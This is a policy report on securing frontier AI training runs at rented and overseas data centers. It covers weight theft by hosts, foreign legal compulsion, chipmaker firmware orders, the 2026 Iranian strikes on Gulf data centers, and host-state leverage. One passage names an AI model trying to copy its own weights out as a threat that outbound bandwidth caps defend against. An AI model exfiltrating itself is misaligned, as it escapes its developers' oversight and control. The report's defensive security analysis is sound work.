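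The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, requires signatories to state which attackers their security should withstand. The list must include insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state, but each company largely decides for itself whether to plan for a hostile government. The code's measures include confidential computing where appropriate, a register of every place that stores unreleased weights, and regular inspections of data centers for unauthorized people or devices.

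### Limits on outbound traffic

The first control listed in Anthropic's February report is a cap on how fast data can leave sensitive systems. A gateway at the edge of the protected network counts outgoing data and slows or blocks anything above the limit. With a cap of 10 megabits per second, for example, stealing a trillion-weight model would take weeks, which gives the security team time to notice. The cap defends well against a remote hacker, a dishonest employee of the developer, or an AI model trying to copy itself, since all of them have to go through the gateway.

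A host controls the network and the building, so even a gateway that the developer runs covers only the traffic that the host routes through it.

If the host already stores the encrypted checkpoint on its own disks, it needs only the 32-byte key to decrypt it. No practical bandwidth cap can stop the key from leaving, since it would pass through a 10-megabit-per-second connection in about 26 microseconds.

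Training also makes a bandwidth cap hard to place. Two sites sharing one run of a trillion-weight model, for example, might exchange 2 terabytes of gradients every 14-second step. The link between them would have to carry more than 1 terabit per second, over 100,000 times the cap. The developer therefore has to put the cap around both sites together and leave the link between them uncapped, even though that link may belong to the host or a telephone company.

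### Hosts that are also rivals, investors and customers

At the end of 2026, Google trains its models mainly on its own machines, while Meta uses its own and rents additional ones. OpenAI rents nearly everything, from companies including Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI (Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026)), trains on its own clusters.

Anthropic has the most complicated arrangement. It rents from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and between May and October 2026 it signed deals with SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029 (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Its software spreads work across chips from Amazon, Google, NVIDIA and AMD. The published figures don't separate training from serving, so it isn't clear which host runs its largest training jobs.

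Amazon, Google and Microsoft all invest in Anthropic, compete with it and buy its products. Anthropic warns its investors that these suppliers could put their own computing needs first, and that they may "gain insight" into Anthropic's business and use it in their own strategy. A host can gain such insight without breaking any encryption, because it can see how many chips a customer orders and when, how much power they draw, and whether a long job keeps running or stops after a week.

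Habryka put the chance that Amazon, Google or Microsoft would consider trying to steal a competitor's model worth the risk within a year at about 6%. He imagined a company that owes 30% of its share price to having the best model and could raise its odds of having it by 10 percentage points through theft. The expected gain would be 3% of the company's value. For theft to be a bad bet, the penalty would have to exceed 30% of the company's value if the chance of getting caught is 10%, or 6% if the chance is 50%.

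Max Hodak, arguing with Habryka on social media, put the chance that a cloud provider would steal a model close to zero, because the theft would be a felony that could send executives to prison and permanently damage the company. Habryka replied that Volkswagen's managers had cheated on emissions tests for a smaller gain. Hodak is probably right about large American companies that rent machines to American customers, and two or three of them own shares in Anthropic, which gives them a further reason to protect it. But deterrence depends heavily on detection, which is poor, and on a court that will punish the thief. A developer can't count on such a court if the provider's own government wants the model.

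SpaceX could hurt a rival more simply by refusing to keep renting to it. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), the 90-day exit clause in the two main agreements takes effect when their initial periods end, in January and March 2027. The two agreements are worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. SpaceX also depends on its customers. One unnamed customer, which Bloomberg has reported is Anthropic, provided 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue. In November, Elon Musk said that Anthropic could seek another 10 gigawatts from SpaceX (*SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres*, International Business Times UK, 2026), more than five times what OpenAI's fleet drew at the end of 2025.

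Smaller hosts bring a different risk, because a company that is struggling to finance its chips may be tempted to save on guards, background checks and spare staff. Customers would not see these cuts on their invoices. Of the roughly $895 billion that Anthropic has committed to spend in total, about $214 billion depends on conditions that may not be met, such as a supplier's ability to raise money or find a building, or falls under contracts that can still be cancelled.

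Renting from many hosts protects a developer against losing any one of them, but it gives a thief more places to try. If each host had a 2% chance of leaking the weights in a given year, and the risks were independent, five hosts with full copies would have a combined chance of

1 − 0.98<sup>5</sup> ≈ 9.6%

A developer can avoid much of this by training at one or two trusted sites and using other sites for work that doesn't need the weights of its best models.

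Anthropic is also trying to depend less on its competitors. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, it has signed five-year leases worth $125.2 billion for dedicated computing capacity. Forlini reports that outside partners will find the land and power and manage the data centers. This means a competitor will no longer run the facilities, but the staff will still work for a company other than Anthropic.

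### Could a developer do better by itself?

Large cloud companies have a strong case that they secure data centers better than their customers could. They have run guarded sites for many years, design some of their own servers and security chips, and can spread the cost of a large security team over thousands of customers. States have also attacked them for a long time. The Cyber Safety Review Board notes that industry researchers connect the group behind the Microsoft theft with a 2009 campaign against Google and more than two dozen other companies. A developer that built its own site would have to quickly hire guards, technicians and network engineers, each of whom would be a new insider.

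The Microsoft findings weaken this case but do not overturn it. A cloud company is a more attractive target than any one customer, and a single key gave access to mailboxes around the world. But the Board found that other large providers already had the controls Microsoft lacked, so a developer learns little from a provider's size alone. The developer should ask how often the provider replaces its signing keys, who its subcontractors are, and whether customers get complete logs by default.

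A developer is probably safer from criminals, foreign hackers and lone insiders with a well-run large cloud provider than in a data center it has just built or with a new company that is still raising money for its chips. This advantage disappears if the developer suspects the provider itself. A provider with excellent engineers and full control of its buildings is also best able to take a model without leaving a trace, whether for its own benefit or because a government has ordered it to.

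## Which governments can compel access

A government can order a cloud company to hand over a customer's data or to change how it runs its machines. Several governments may have this power over one overseas cluster, because the building, the cloud company, the developer and the chipmaker can each fall under a different country's law. Brookings points out that even close allies have their own legal powers and intelligence services, which don't always serve American interests.

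Suppose a French developer rents a cluster in Abu Dhabi from an American cloud company. The servers have Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs, and the developer keeps its checkpoint keys on a server in Paris.

| Government | Its hold on the training run | What it might order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United Arab Emirates | The building, the machines and the local staff | Entry, seizure or a shutdown |
| United States | The cloud company and both chipmakers | Disclosure of data, help with surveillance, perhaps signed firmware |
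| France | The developer and its key server | Disclosure of weights or keys |
| United Kingdom | None, unless one of the companies offers services there | Changes to a company's encryption |
| China | Only Chinese staff or suppliers | Secret assistance |

### American warrants for data stored abroad

In 2016, an appeals court ruled that an American warrant did not cover emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. Congress ended the dispute with the CLOUD Act of 2018, which requires a provider to disclose customer data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States. The French developer therefore gains no protection from American warrants by training in Abu Dhabi instead of Virginia.

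The U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019) argues that the act only clarified existing law. It adds that the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime, requires its more than 60 members to have a similar power over companies on their territory. If the American company runs the Abu Dhabi site through a local subsidiary, a court would have to decide whether the parent controls the data.

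To get a warrant for stored content, investigators must show a judge probable cause that the data contains evidence of a specific crime. The US Justice Department says it doesn't use these warrants to get trade secrets for American companies. The CLOUD Act would therefore be an awkward way to take a competitor's model, although an investigation into sanctions violations, for example, might give prosecutors a reason to demand a model. The department also advises prosecutors to approach a business customer directly if that is practical, so the demand might go to the developer rather than the cloud provider.

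If prosecutors go to the cloud company instead, they don't have to tell the developer. The company may tell the developer unless a judge forbids it. Under Justice Department policy, such gag orders should generally last no more than a year, which is enough time for four consecutive 90-day training runs.

The developer also has little say in any appeal. Under the U.S. Code (2018), a provider has 14 days to object that disclosure would break another country's law, but only if that country has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States. Britain and Australia were the first to sign one, and the EU began negotiating in 2019. For other countries, a judge would weigh the competing interests under older legal principles. The U.S. Code also bars the developer from suing the provider for obeying the warrant.

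### Surveillance under section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets American intelligence agencies collect the communications of non-Americans believed to be abroad, with the help of companies that carry or store them. The targets don't have to be suspected of a crime. A special court approves the general procedures for up to a year, and the government then sends directives to the companies without seeking a court order for each target. A French company can be a target because FISA counts corporations as persons.

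In 2024, Congress widened the range of companies that can be compelled to give access under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), after a court ruled that one company did not count as a provider. The digital rights group EFF cites a *New York Times* report that this company was a data center. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025), the law now covers other service providers with access to equipment that transmits or stores communications. It exempts homes, hotels, restaurants and community facilities, but not data centers.

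EFF warns that the new wording could include landlords and maintenance workers. The Senate intelligence committee called it a "technical modification" in the Congressional Record's *Explanatory Statement on the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2024). Under either reading, a developer that leases only a building from an American landlord and brings its own servers may still be within the law's reach.

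It is less clear whether a section 702 directive could apply to a checkpoint that never leaves Abu Dhabi. The Congressional Research Service describes section 702 as a way to collect information from communications systems inside the United States, and the provision on data stored abroad is in a different law, the CLOUD Act. But University of Cologne researchers concluded in a legal opinion for Germany's interior ministry that American authorities could use both laws to obtain data from European data centers.

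Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, but surveillance under it continues because existing orders stay valid until they run out. The special surveillance court approved the latest procedures on March 17, according to the Brennan Center. In 2008, Yahoo refused to obey a directive after an earlier surveillance law had lapsed, and lost in court. Companies can still challenge a directive before the special court, but it can hold them in contempt if they disobey its orders, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026).

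Section 702 expires on March 17, 2027 (Sledge, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026). By November 18, Congress had not settled whether to renew it through the annual defense bill (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, 2026). The main reform under discussion, which would require a warrant for searches of Americans' communications, wouldn't help the French developer.

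A complete lapse would help more, because the government would then generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one. It would be hard to show this for a private French company, though it might not be for a state-owned one.

### The host state's power over the site

UAE officials can search a data center in the country in person, so they don't need to persuade an American company to send them data. Under the country's criminal procedure, public prosecutors can authorize a search themselves. The UAE's 2021 data protection law does little to limit such searches, since it covers only personal data and exempts data held by security and judicial authorities.

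Abu Dhabi has a financial free zone that applies English common law to business disputes. A developer could sign its contract there and use the zone's respected commercial court, but UAE federal criminal law would still apply.

Saudi Arabia's position is similar. Its 2007 cybercrime law directs the telecommunications regulator to support security agencies during investigations, and its data protection law lets companies disclose personal data to public bodies for security purposes. Much less public information seems to exist about secret orders in either country than about those in the United States or Britain, so a developer can't easily estimate how often they occur or find out whether anyone has successfully challenged one.

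Formal powers may also matter less in the Gulf. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs G42, the Abu Dhabi company behind the country's largest AI campus. A government with that kind of influence over a landlord may not need a legal order to get access. Governments can also recruit employees. In 2022, an American jury convicted a former Twitter employee of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia, in a case about access to the accounts of the kingdom's critics.

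### The developer's home state, and Britain's secret notices

Encryption keys held in Paris are out of the UAE's direct reach, but French courts can reach them. In France, anyone who refuses to hand over a key for encryption that may have been used in a crime faces up to three years in prison and a fine of €270,000. Since August 2026, an EU regulation on electronic evidence has also let authorities in one member state order a provider that serves the EU to produce data, wherever it is stored. The provider normally has ten days to comply. An American cloud company with European customers would be covered too.

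Britain has a more unusual power, the technical capability notice. Under section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a notice can require a telecommunications company to maintain the ability to assist with surveillance, including by removing encryption that the company itself applied. The authorities need a separate warrant to collect any data. Notices can apply to companies and systems abroad, and an independent judicial commissioner must approve them. The recipient can ask the government for a review but may not reveal the notice without permission. This power could matter if the developer rented from a British company such as Nscale, though nobody appears to have tested whether renting out a training cluster makes a company a telecommunications operator.

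The only well-documented case involves Apple's Advanced Data Protection, which keeps the encryption keys for users' iCloud data on their own devices, so Apple can't read the data. Apple withdrew the feature for British users in February 2025 after it received a notice from the British government, according to *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026).

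Apple's challenge shows how hard it is to contest such a notice. The government first wanted the existence of the case kept secret, and then refused to confirm or deny the notice. In November 2026, a tribunal ruled against that refusal and confirmed that Apple had received one (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026)). The tribunal has not yet considered whether the notice is lawful, and will probably do so in the first half of 2027, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). That is about two years after Apple went to court, and a training run would be over long before then.

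### China's National Intelligence Law

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, passed in 2017, requires all organizations and citizens to support and cooperate with national intelligence work and to keep that work secret. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request their help. People who obstruct the work can face up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution in serious cases. The law allows people to report abuses but sets out no way to contest a request in court.

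Chinese officials have denied that the law requires companies to install backdoors, and legal scholars disagree about how far it applies outside China. A developer has little reason to rely on a narrow reading of the law, because it would probably never learn of a request. In the Abu Dhabi example, the law would matter if the American cloud company used engineers in China for maintenance, as Microsoft did for the Pentagon. It also matters to anyone who rents from a Chinese cloud company and to Chinese developers that train abroad.

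### Whether weights count as data

Legislators wrote most of these laws with emails, calls and customer records in mind. No court appears to have decided whether model weights count.

The American law on stored communications is the hardest to apply. It covers communications that a customer sends to a computing service, along with material "created by means of computer processing" of those communications. Weights seem to fit this description, because the developer uploads data and code and the cluster processes them to produce the weights.

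There are two good reasons to doubt that the American law on compelled access covers model weights. The law defines the contents of a communication as its substance or meaning, which is a poor fit for a trillion numbers that nobody sent as a message. It also applies only to computing services offered "to the public", and a cluster that a cloud company builds for one customer under a negotiated contract might not qualify.

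Winning this argument might not help a developer much, because prosecutors could still try an ordinary subpoena, which American courts have long enforced for some company records held abroad. Other countries' definitions leave less room for doubt. Britain's act defines communications to include "data of any description", and the EU's regulation on electronic evidence covers "any data in a digital format". The UAE's police can take the disks as physical objects, without having to show that their contents fit a definition.

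### What Europe has learned from American clouds

European governments have worked on the same problem for years, mostly to protect citizens' data and public services. In July 2020, the EU's highest court struck down an agreement on transfers of personal data to the United States. The court found that section 702 allowed more surveillance than was strictly necessary and gave Europeans no adequate way to challenge it in court.

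In June 2025, a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, to guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without France's approval. Carniaux said he could not guarantee this, but added that such a transfer had never happened. His answer is good evidence of what the law allows, but little evidence of what American agencies do. Any American cloud company, including one that hosts a frontier training run, would probably have to give the same answer.

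A second case showed that a provider's home state can also interrupt a service. The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after American sanctions. Microsoft said it never stopped serving the court as a whole.

The EU and its members have responded in several ways:

- France's strictest cloud certificate, SecNumCloud, limits non-European shareholders to 24% each and 39% together.
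- The EU's Data Act, which took effect in September 2025, requires cloud companies to try to prevent foreign governments from getting non-personal data in ways that conflict with European law.
- The European Commission published a scale in October 2025 for scoring cloud services on their independence, including exposure to foreign law, for a tender worth up to €180 million.
- The Commission's program for 2026 included a Cloud and AI Development Act, partly to expand Europe's own computing capacity.

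These measures would do little to protect a cluster in Abu Dhabi. The Data Act, for example, protects non-personal data held in the EU. A French developer that trains in the UAE loses that protection and gets no equivalent there.

### Data embassies

Estonia keeps copies of important state records, such as its population and land registers, in a government data center in Luxembourg. A 2017 treaty protects the rooms that hold them much like an embassy. Luxembourg's officials can't enter without Estonia's consent, and Luxembourg's courts can't order a search or seizure.

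The arrangement works well for Estonia, but a commercial training cluster is a different case. Estonia owns the data and is a party to the treaty. The system is small, and Luxembourg is a fellow EU and NATO member with no obvious interest in Estonian land records. A company can't sign such a treaty, so France would have to sponsor the developer's cluster. The host state would also give up power over one of the most valuable industrial sites on its territory.

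Saudi Arabia proposed something closer to a commercial version in April 2025. Its draft Global AI Hub Law describes three types of data center:

- A private hub is for a foreign government's own use, under an agreement with Saudi Arabia.
- An extended hub has a private operator but follows the law of the foreign country that sponsors it.
- A virtual hub lets a service provider store customers' data under the law of a chosen foreign country, with help from Saudi authorities in enforcing that country's court orders.

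A virtual hub under French law would suit the developer best, but it would address the risk from only one of the governments in the table. The United States could still send a warrant to an American cloud company, and choosing French law would expose the hub to orders from French courts.

The greater weakness of a data embassy is enforcement. If Saudi Arabia broke its promise and took the weights during a crisis, France could protest or retaliate, but neither would get the weights back. A data embassy is therefore most useful against routine police requests and commercial lawsuits, where the host government wants to protect its reputation, and least useful when the host decides that a model is worth a diplomatic dispute.

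### Treaties and contracts

Treaties on electronic evidence mostly make disclosure easier. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the only legal effect of a CLOUD Act agreement is to remove conflicts between two countries' laws for qualifying orders. This helps providers that would otherwise have to break one country's law, but their customers lose an argument against disclosure. The agreements cover only serious crime, require independent oversight and forbid bulk collection. An investment treaty might give a developer compensation if the host state seized its property, though probably years later and only in money.

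A contract can require the cloud company to challenge every order, notify the developer when the law permits and refuse informal requests. These terms are easy to include, and they are useful because a company that wants to cooperate with a government may otherwise do so without being forced. The terms can't override a valid order, and a gag order can prevent the company from notifying the developer.

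### Keys in another country

Encryption gives stronger protection because a cloud company can't hand over a key it doesn't have. If the American company stores only an encrypted checkpoint, a warrant gets the government 16 terabytes of ciphertext. The Justice Department says the CLOUD Act creates no new power to make providers decrypt data.

The developer should apply the encryption with its own software, not the cloud provider's. Britain's notices concern protection applied by a company or on its behalf, so the government could make demands about Apple's feature even though Apple held no keys. The developer also shouldn't give anyone in Abu Dhabi the power to release a key, because the police can detain local employees and threaten them until they release it.

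The encryption key has to be in the machines during training, so the host state could try to break into the confidential virtual machine (CVM) that holds it. The US government can use a section 702 directive to demand technical assistance as well as stored data. Whether it could use one to force a cloud company to attack its own customer's CVM is untested.

### What a host state gains from seizing encrypted machines

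If the UAE openly seized 72,000 GPUs, it would gain hardware worth about $2.5 billion, assuming a price of $35,000 each. The government could use them for its own models, at least until it needed spare parts, new firmware or American export licenses.

It wouldn't automatically get the French model. Cutting the power would erase the keys and leave only encrypted checkpoints. The developer could also program each CVM to erase its keys if it receives no signal from Paris for an hour, though a broken cable would then stop the run too.

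The developer would still lose its cluster in the seizure, along with any work it hadn't copied elsewhere. Copying a 16-terabyte checkpoint to France every six hours would require a connection of about 6 gigabits per second. These copies would limit the lost work to roughly six hours plus the time the last copy took, but the developer would need another cluster of similar size to continue. A government could therefore threaten seizure to demand money, access to the model or political favors, without decrypting anything.

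Quiet access is more dangerous for the weights. The host government could order the operator to admit government technicians and otherwise carry on as usual. The machines would keep running with the keys in memory, and the technicians could attempt an attack such as DDRop during what looked like ordinary repairs. The developer's best defense is to have its own people at the site, but the host government controls their visas.

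### Orders to a chipmaker

A government could also try to make Intel, AMD or NVIDIA sign altered firmware or certify a false attestation key. Either could let a compromised machine send the attestation report the developer expected, with a valid signature, and the key server in Paris would then release the checkpoint key.

The closest precedent is from 2016, when the FBI wanted to unlock an iPhone after a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. A judge used a 1789 law, which lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their decisions, to order Apple to write and sign software that would disable some of the phone's protections. Apple refused, and the government dropped the case after it got into the phone another way. A judge in New York rejected a similar request about another phone. No higher court settled whether the government can compel a company to sign software for use against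 its own customers.

There appears to be no public case of a government forcing a chipmaker to do this. Intel and AMD would have strong reasons to fight such an order, since its discovery would damage trust in every chip they sell. But the precedents don't rule one out, and a secret order might never become public.

The UAE has little legal power over an American chipmaker, although it could threaten to buy elsewhere. The United States is in a much stronger position because it has authority over both the chipmakers and the cloud company. It would need both, because the cloud company would have to install the chipmaker's altered firmware on the right machines. Using a CPU and a GPU from different makers doesn't protect the developer, because the GPU's protection depends on the CPU's.

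Publishing firmware would make changes to it harder to hide. Intel and AMD have released source code for important parts of their confidential computing firmware, which outside experts can inspect. A stronger system would record every signed version in a public log and have the chips reject any version missing from it, though the chipmaker would still design the part of the chip that enforces this rule.

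Moving the cluster from Abu Dhabi to Marseille and renting it from a French company would remove the UAE's power over the building and much of the US government's power over the host. The developer would still depend on processors and signing keys from companies subject to American law.

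## War, dependence and the physical safety of overseas sites

Encryption can keep a model secret from the country that hosts it, but a developer can still lose the use of an overseas cluster if somebody attacks it or the host state makes it too slow or expensive to use.

### The strikes of March 2026

After the United States and Israel began bombing Iran in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf countries that host American forces. In early March, its drones damaged two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* describes this as possibly the first time anyone had targeted data centers in a war.

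AWS's UAE region has three availability zones, separate data centers that back one another up. At about 4:30 p.m. local time on March 1, objects struck one zone and started a fire, according to AWS notices quoted in MEED's *Amazon data centre hit highlights sector vulnerabilities* (2026). The next morning AWS reported a "localised power issue" in a second zone. It soon confirmed that drones had directly struck two sites in the UAE and that another drone had landed near its site in Bahrain (Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026)). The strikes damaged the buildings and their power supply, and water used to fight the fires ruined more equipment.

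Customers who had spread their systems over several zones had planned for losing one zone, but two failed. AWS reported high failure rates for moving data in or out, according to CRN's *‘Objects’ Strike, Spark Fire At AWS Data Center In The Middle East*. Banking, payment, ride-sharing and food delivery services went down. 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai* reports that AWS told customers to recover from remote backups in other regions, "ideally in Europe". On March 3, the software company Red Hat noted in its public log, *AWS Outage* (2026), that the AWS control panel was working again but most of the services behind it were not.

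The damage grew as the war went on. Iran hit the sites several times, and AWS came to expect months of repairs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*. On September 15, AWS stopped trying to recover data that customers had kept only in the first UAE zone hit, though it is still trying to recover the rest of the UAE data. It also stopped trying to recover all data that customers had kept only in the Bahrain region, even if they had spread it over several zones. The damage in Bahrain exceeded what AWS had designed its multi-zone services to withstand (InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026)).

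Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that most customers were running again in other regions by then, using backups or data they could still copy. AWS is replacing the equipment but has given no date for reopening. Amazon plans to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure, so a lack of money is probably not causing the delay.

Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military. Iranian state media made a similar claim about the Bahrain site, according to Brookings. The US military uses AWS, including to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, but the military hasn't disclosed whether the strikes affected its work. The banks and delivery companies that lost service had no part in the war. A developer could likewise be harmed if its host were attacked for serving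 other customers.

There appears to be no public report that the strikes interrupted a frontier training run. The region's largest planned site for frontier AI was still under construction.

### Stargate UAE

Stargate UAE is a 1-gigawatt (GW) cluster in Abu Dhabi and the first part of a planned 5 GW campus. Under the May 2025 design, the campus would cover 10 square miles and run on nuclear, solar and gas power. G42 would build the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it (Varghese, in *Stargate UAE*).

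In April 2026, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and included a map with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The site's location had not been public. Two people familiar with the matter confirmed to Reuters that it was near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has also attacked.

Reuters, citing six unnamed people, reported in September that the UAE was revising the plan for the full campus (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). Four of them said the single campus would probably become a network of data centers across the country. Officials were considering underground halls, blast-resistant concrete, and additional backup power and cooling. They were also adding interceptors and electronic jamming to the design. Reuters could not establish how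 close the new plan was to completion. G42 said work was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviewed the project's details.

The first phase of Stargate UAE is staying where it is, with some added protection against air attack. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that the first two buildings, meant for 200 megawatts (MW), were complete by December 8, 2026. The earlier target was the third quarter, according to *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (Kamel, 2025), so the war seems to have delayed the first phase by a few months at most.

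No one appears to have announced that the Stargate UAE cluster is switched on. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, updated on November 18, put the site's running capacity at zero and projected 200 MW for December and the full gigawatt for January 2028. These dates are rough because the latest satellite image was a year old. The UAE's ambassador confirmed in May that a first batch of advanced NVIDIA chips had reached the country (UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*), though they may not have gone to this site.

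Saudi Arabia is also continuing to build. Humain, backed by the country's sovereign wealth fund, plans more than 6 GW and says it is on schedule despite the war, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026).

### What destruction would cost a training run

If a strike destroyed a cluster on day 60 of a 90-day run and every checkpoint was in the same building, the developer would lose 60 days of training. At the rate Anthropic pays SpaceX, that is about $2.5 billion of computing. Copying a checkpoint to another continent every six hours would cut the loss to roughly $10 million.

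Storing the 16-terabyte copy costs a few hundred dollars a month at ordinary cloud prices, and the network connection that carries it costs far less than the cluster. The developer has to send the copy in advance, because after the March strikes AWS customers had trouble getting data out even where it had survived. The Bahrain losses show that a second building in the same region may not be far enough away. The developer also needs copies of its data, code and decryption keys.

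A copy preserves the work but doesn't replace the machines. The table shows how much training time would remain after the strike, not counting the time needed to find another cluster. It assumes that a cluster half the size trains at half the speed.

| | Replacement of the same size | Replacement of half the size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recent checkpoint held abroad | 30 days | 60 days |
| No surviving checkpoint | 90 days | 180 days |

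The search for replacement compute could easily take longer than the training. Epoch AI assumes each building at Stargate UAE takes about a year and a half to construct, and it puts the capital cost of the first 200 MW at $7.6 billion. It rates that capacity as equal to 253,000 H100s, which is roughly 100,000 of the newer chips planned for the site, each worth about two and a half H100s. Reported export agreements allow G42 and Oracle about that many chips a year, so a strike could destroy a full year's supply.

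A large developer would probably not wait for that. It could stop research experiments at its other sites and move the training run to those machines. 200 MW is about a tenth of what OpenAI's whole fleet drew at the end of 2025, so the loss would be serious but not crippling. A smaller company with a single rented cluster might have nowhere to move its run.

If an overseas data center is destroyed, the AI developer using it may not bear the financial loss. Epoch AI thinks G42 probably owns the chips at Stargate UAE. If so, OpenAI would lose computing capacity, but G42 or its insurers would bear the cost of the hardware.

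A strike that only damages the site also creates a security problem. Firefighters and emergency repair crews enter the halls, and nobody has time to check them against an access list. Since an attack like DDRop needs only one short visit to a server, a careful developer would have to inspect the surviving machines before sending them a key again.

### Hardening, dispersal and air defense

Brookings points out that an attacker can take a large cluster offline by damaging its cooling systems, transformers or generators, without reaching the chips. It considers hardening and air defense costly and possibly unreliable against a long campaign of cheap drones. Neither Brookings nor Reuters gives prices for these measures, so any comparison of their costs is rough.

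Putting servers underground protects them best, but nearly all the electricity a cluster uses turns into heat. A 200 MW hall has to shed about 200 MW of heat, so it would still need large cooling equipment at the surface, where the power lines also come in. The UAE is mostly flat, and its mountains are in the north and northeast, closer to Iran than Abu Dhabi is. Officials are considering mountain sites for the most sensitive data, such as military data, but not necessarily for commercial training.

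If hardening added 10% to the cost of a $7.6 billion site, it would pay for itself only if it cut the chance of total loss over the site's life by at least 10 percentage points. This counts only the replacement cost, and a government that wants to reassure foreign investors might reasonably pay more.

Air defenses have to stop nearly every drone to protect a site. If each drone has a 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is 64% for 20 drones and 92% for 50. Fifty drones at $50,000 each would cost $2.5 million, a tiny fraction of the price of the site. One drone may do only limited damage, but it could hit a transformer. Air defenses also have to protect airports, oil terminals and cities, which may take priority over a data center. The base next to Stargate UAE may bring better protection, but it is also a target.

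Spreading compute across several sites limits what one attack can destroy. Suppose each site has a 10% chance of being hit in a given year, independently of the others. A developer with a single campus then has a 10% chance of losing everything. With five sites, the chance of losing at least one rises to 41%, but the chance of losing all five is 0.001%. In a war the risks are not independent, as the strikes on three AWS sites within days showed, so the real chance of losing all five is far higher.

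Spreading data centers across several sites protects the UAE's total computing capacity more than it protects any one training run. At roughly 2 kilowatts per chip, a 1 GW site could hold about 500,000 chips, so even a very large run could fit inside a single site. A strike on that site would then stop the run, and the surviving sites could take over only if they had spare capacity. Splitting the run across sites would require very fast links between them, and the loss of any site or link would interrupt it.

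| Measure | Main cost | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforced buildings, backup power and cooling | Extra construction and duplicate equipment | Repeated strikes; damage to the grid outside |
| Underground halls | Excavation and slower building | Cooling and power stay exposed |
| Air defense | Interceptors, radar and crews for as long as the threat lasts | Large numbers of cheap drones |
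| Dispersal | More sites to guard, connect and staff | All sites may be in range of the same enemy |
| Checkpoints on another continent | Storage and a fast line | Saves the work but not the machines; another place to steal from |

A developer can arrange only the last of these by itself. It should do so at every site, including domestic ones, because fires and floods also destroy data centers.

### Pressure from the host state

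A host state can also cut off or limit access to a data center without attacking or seizing it. Brookings warns that if the United States comes to depend on data centers abroad, host states may gain leverage over American technological and economic decisions, and that moving away would be costly.

A developer that relies on an overseas data center faces what economists call a hold-up problem. Before construction, the host government competes for the project by offering cheap power and quick permits. Afterward, the developer can't move the buildings or the grid connection, or the chips if the landlord owns them. The government can then ask for more, as long as paying costs the developer less than leaving.

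Electricity is the strongest of these tools. The full 5 GW campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). A government that restricted the campus's supply during a hot summer could plausibly blame the grid. If computing fell in proportion to power, a 20% cut would stretch the last 30 days of a training run to 37.5 days.

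Permits matter most while a site is growing. Stargate UAE needs perhaps eight more buildings to reach 1 GW, and the authorities could delay any of them. Hardware in the cluster fails every day, so they could also shrink it slowly by holding spare parts at customs. Or they could impose a tax too small to justify abandoning the site. For example, 1% a year on the $37.9 billion that Epoch AI estimates for the full gigawatt would be $379 million.

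Investment gives the Gulf states influence beyond their borders. OpenAI signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi in November 2026, including one with the sovereign investor Mubadala (Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*). Funds from the region were then reportedly discussing whether to join a $20–30 billion financing round for the company, according to Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*. MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology investor, belongs to the group that bought the American data center company Aligned at a $40 billion valuation (Rahman (2026), in *BlackRock-MGX consortium commits $5bn for Aligned Data Centres after closing acquisition*). A developer that trains in Virginia may therefore still depend on Gulf money. An investor has less immediate power than an electricity supplier, though, because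 it can refuse to invest more but can't easily withdraw what it has already invested.

There seems to be no public case of a host state using any of these tools against a frontier developer. They would work better against a developer with few alternatives, so a foreign host can demand more when it is harder to build at home. AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed AI data centers in their area, and an International Energy Agency estimate that grid constraints could delay about a fifth of planned projects.

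### How far the comparison with Taiwan holds

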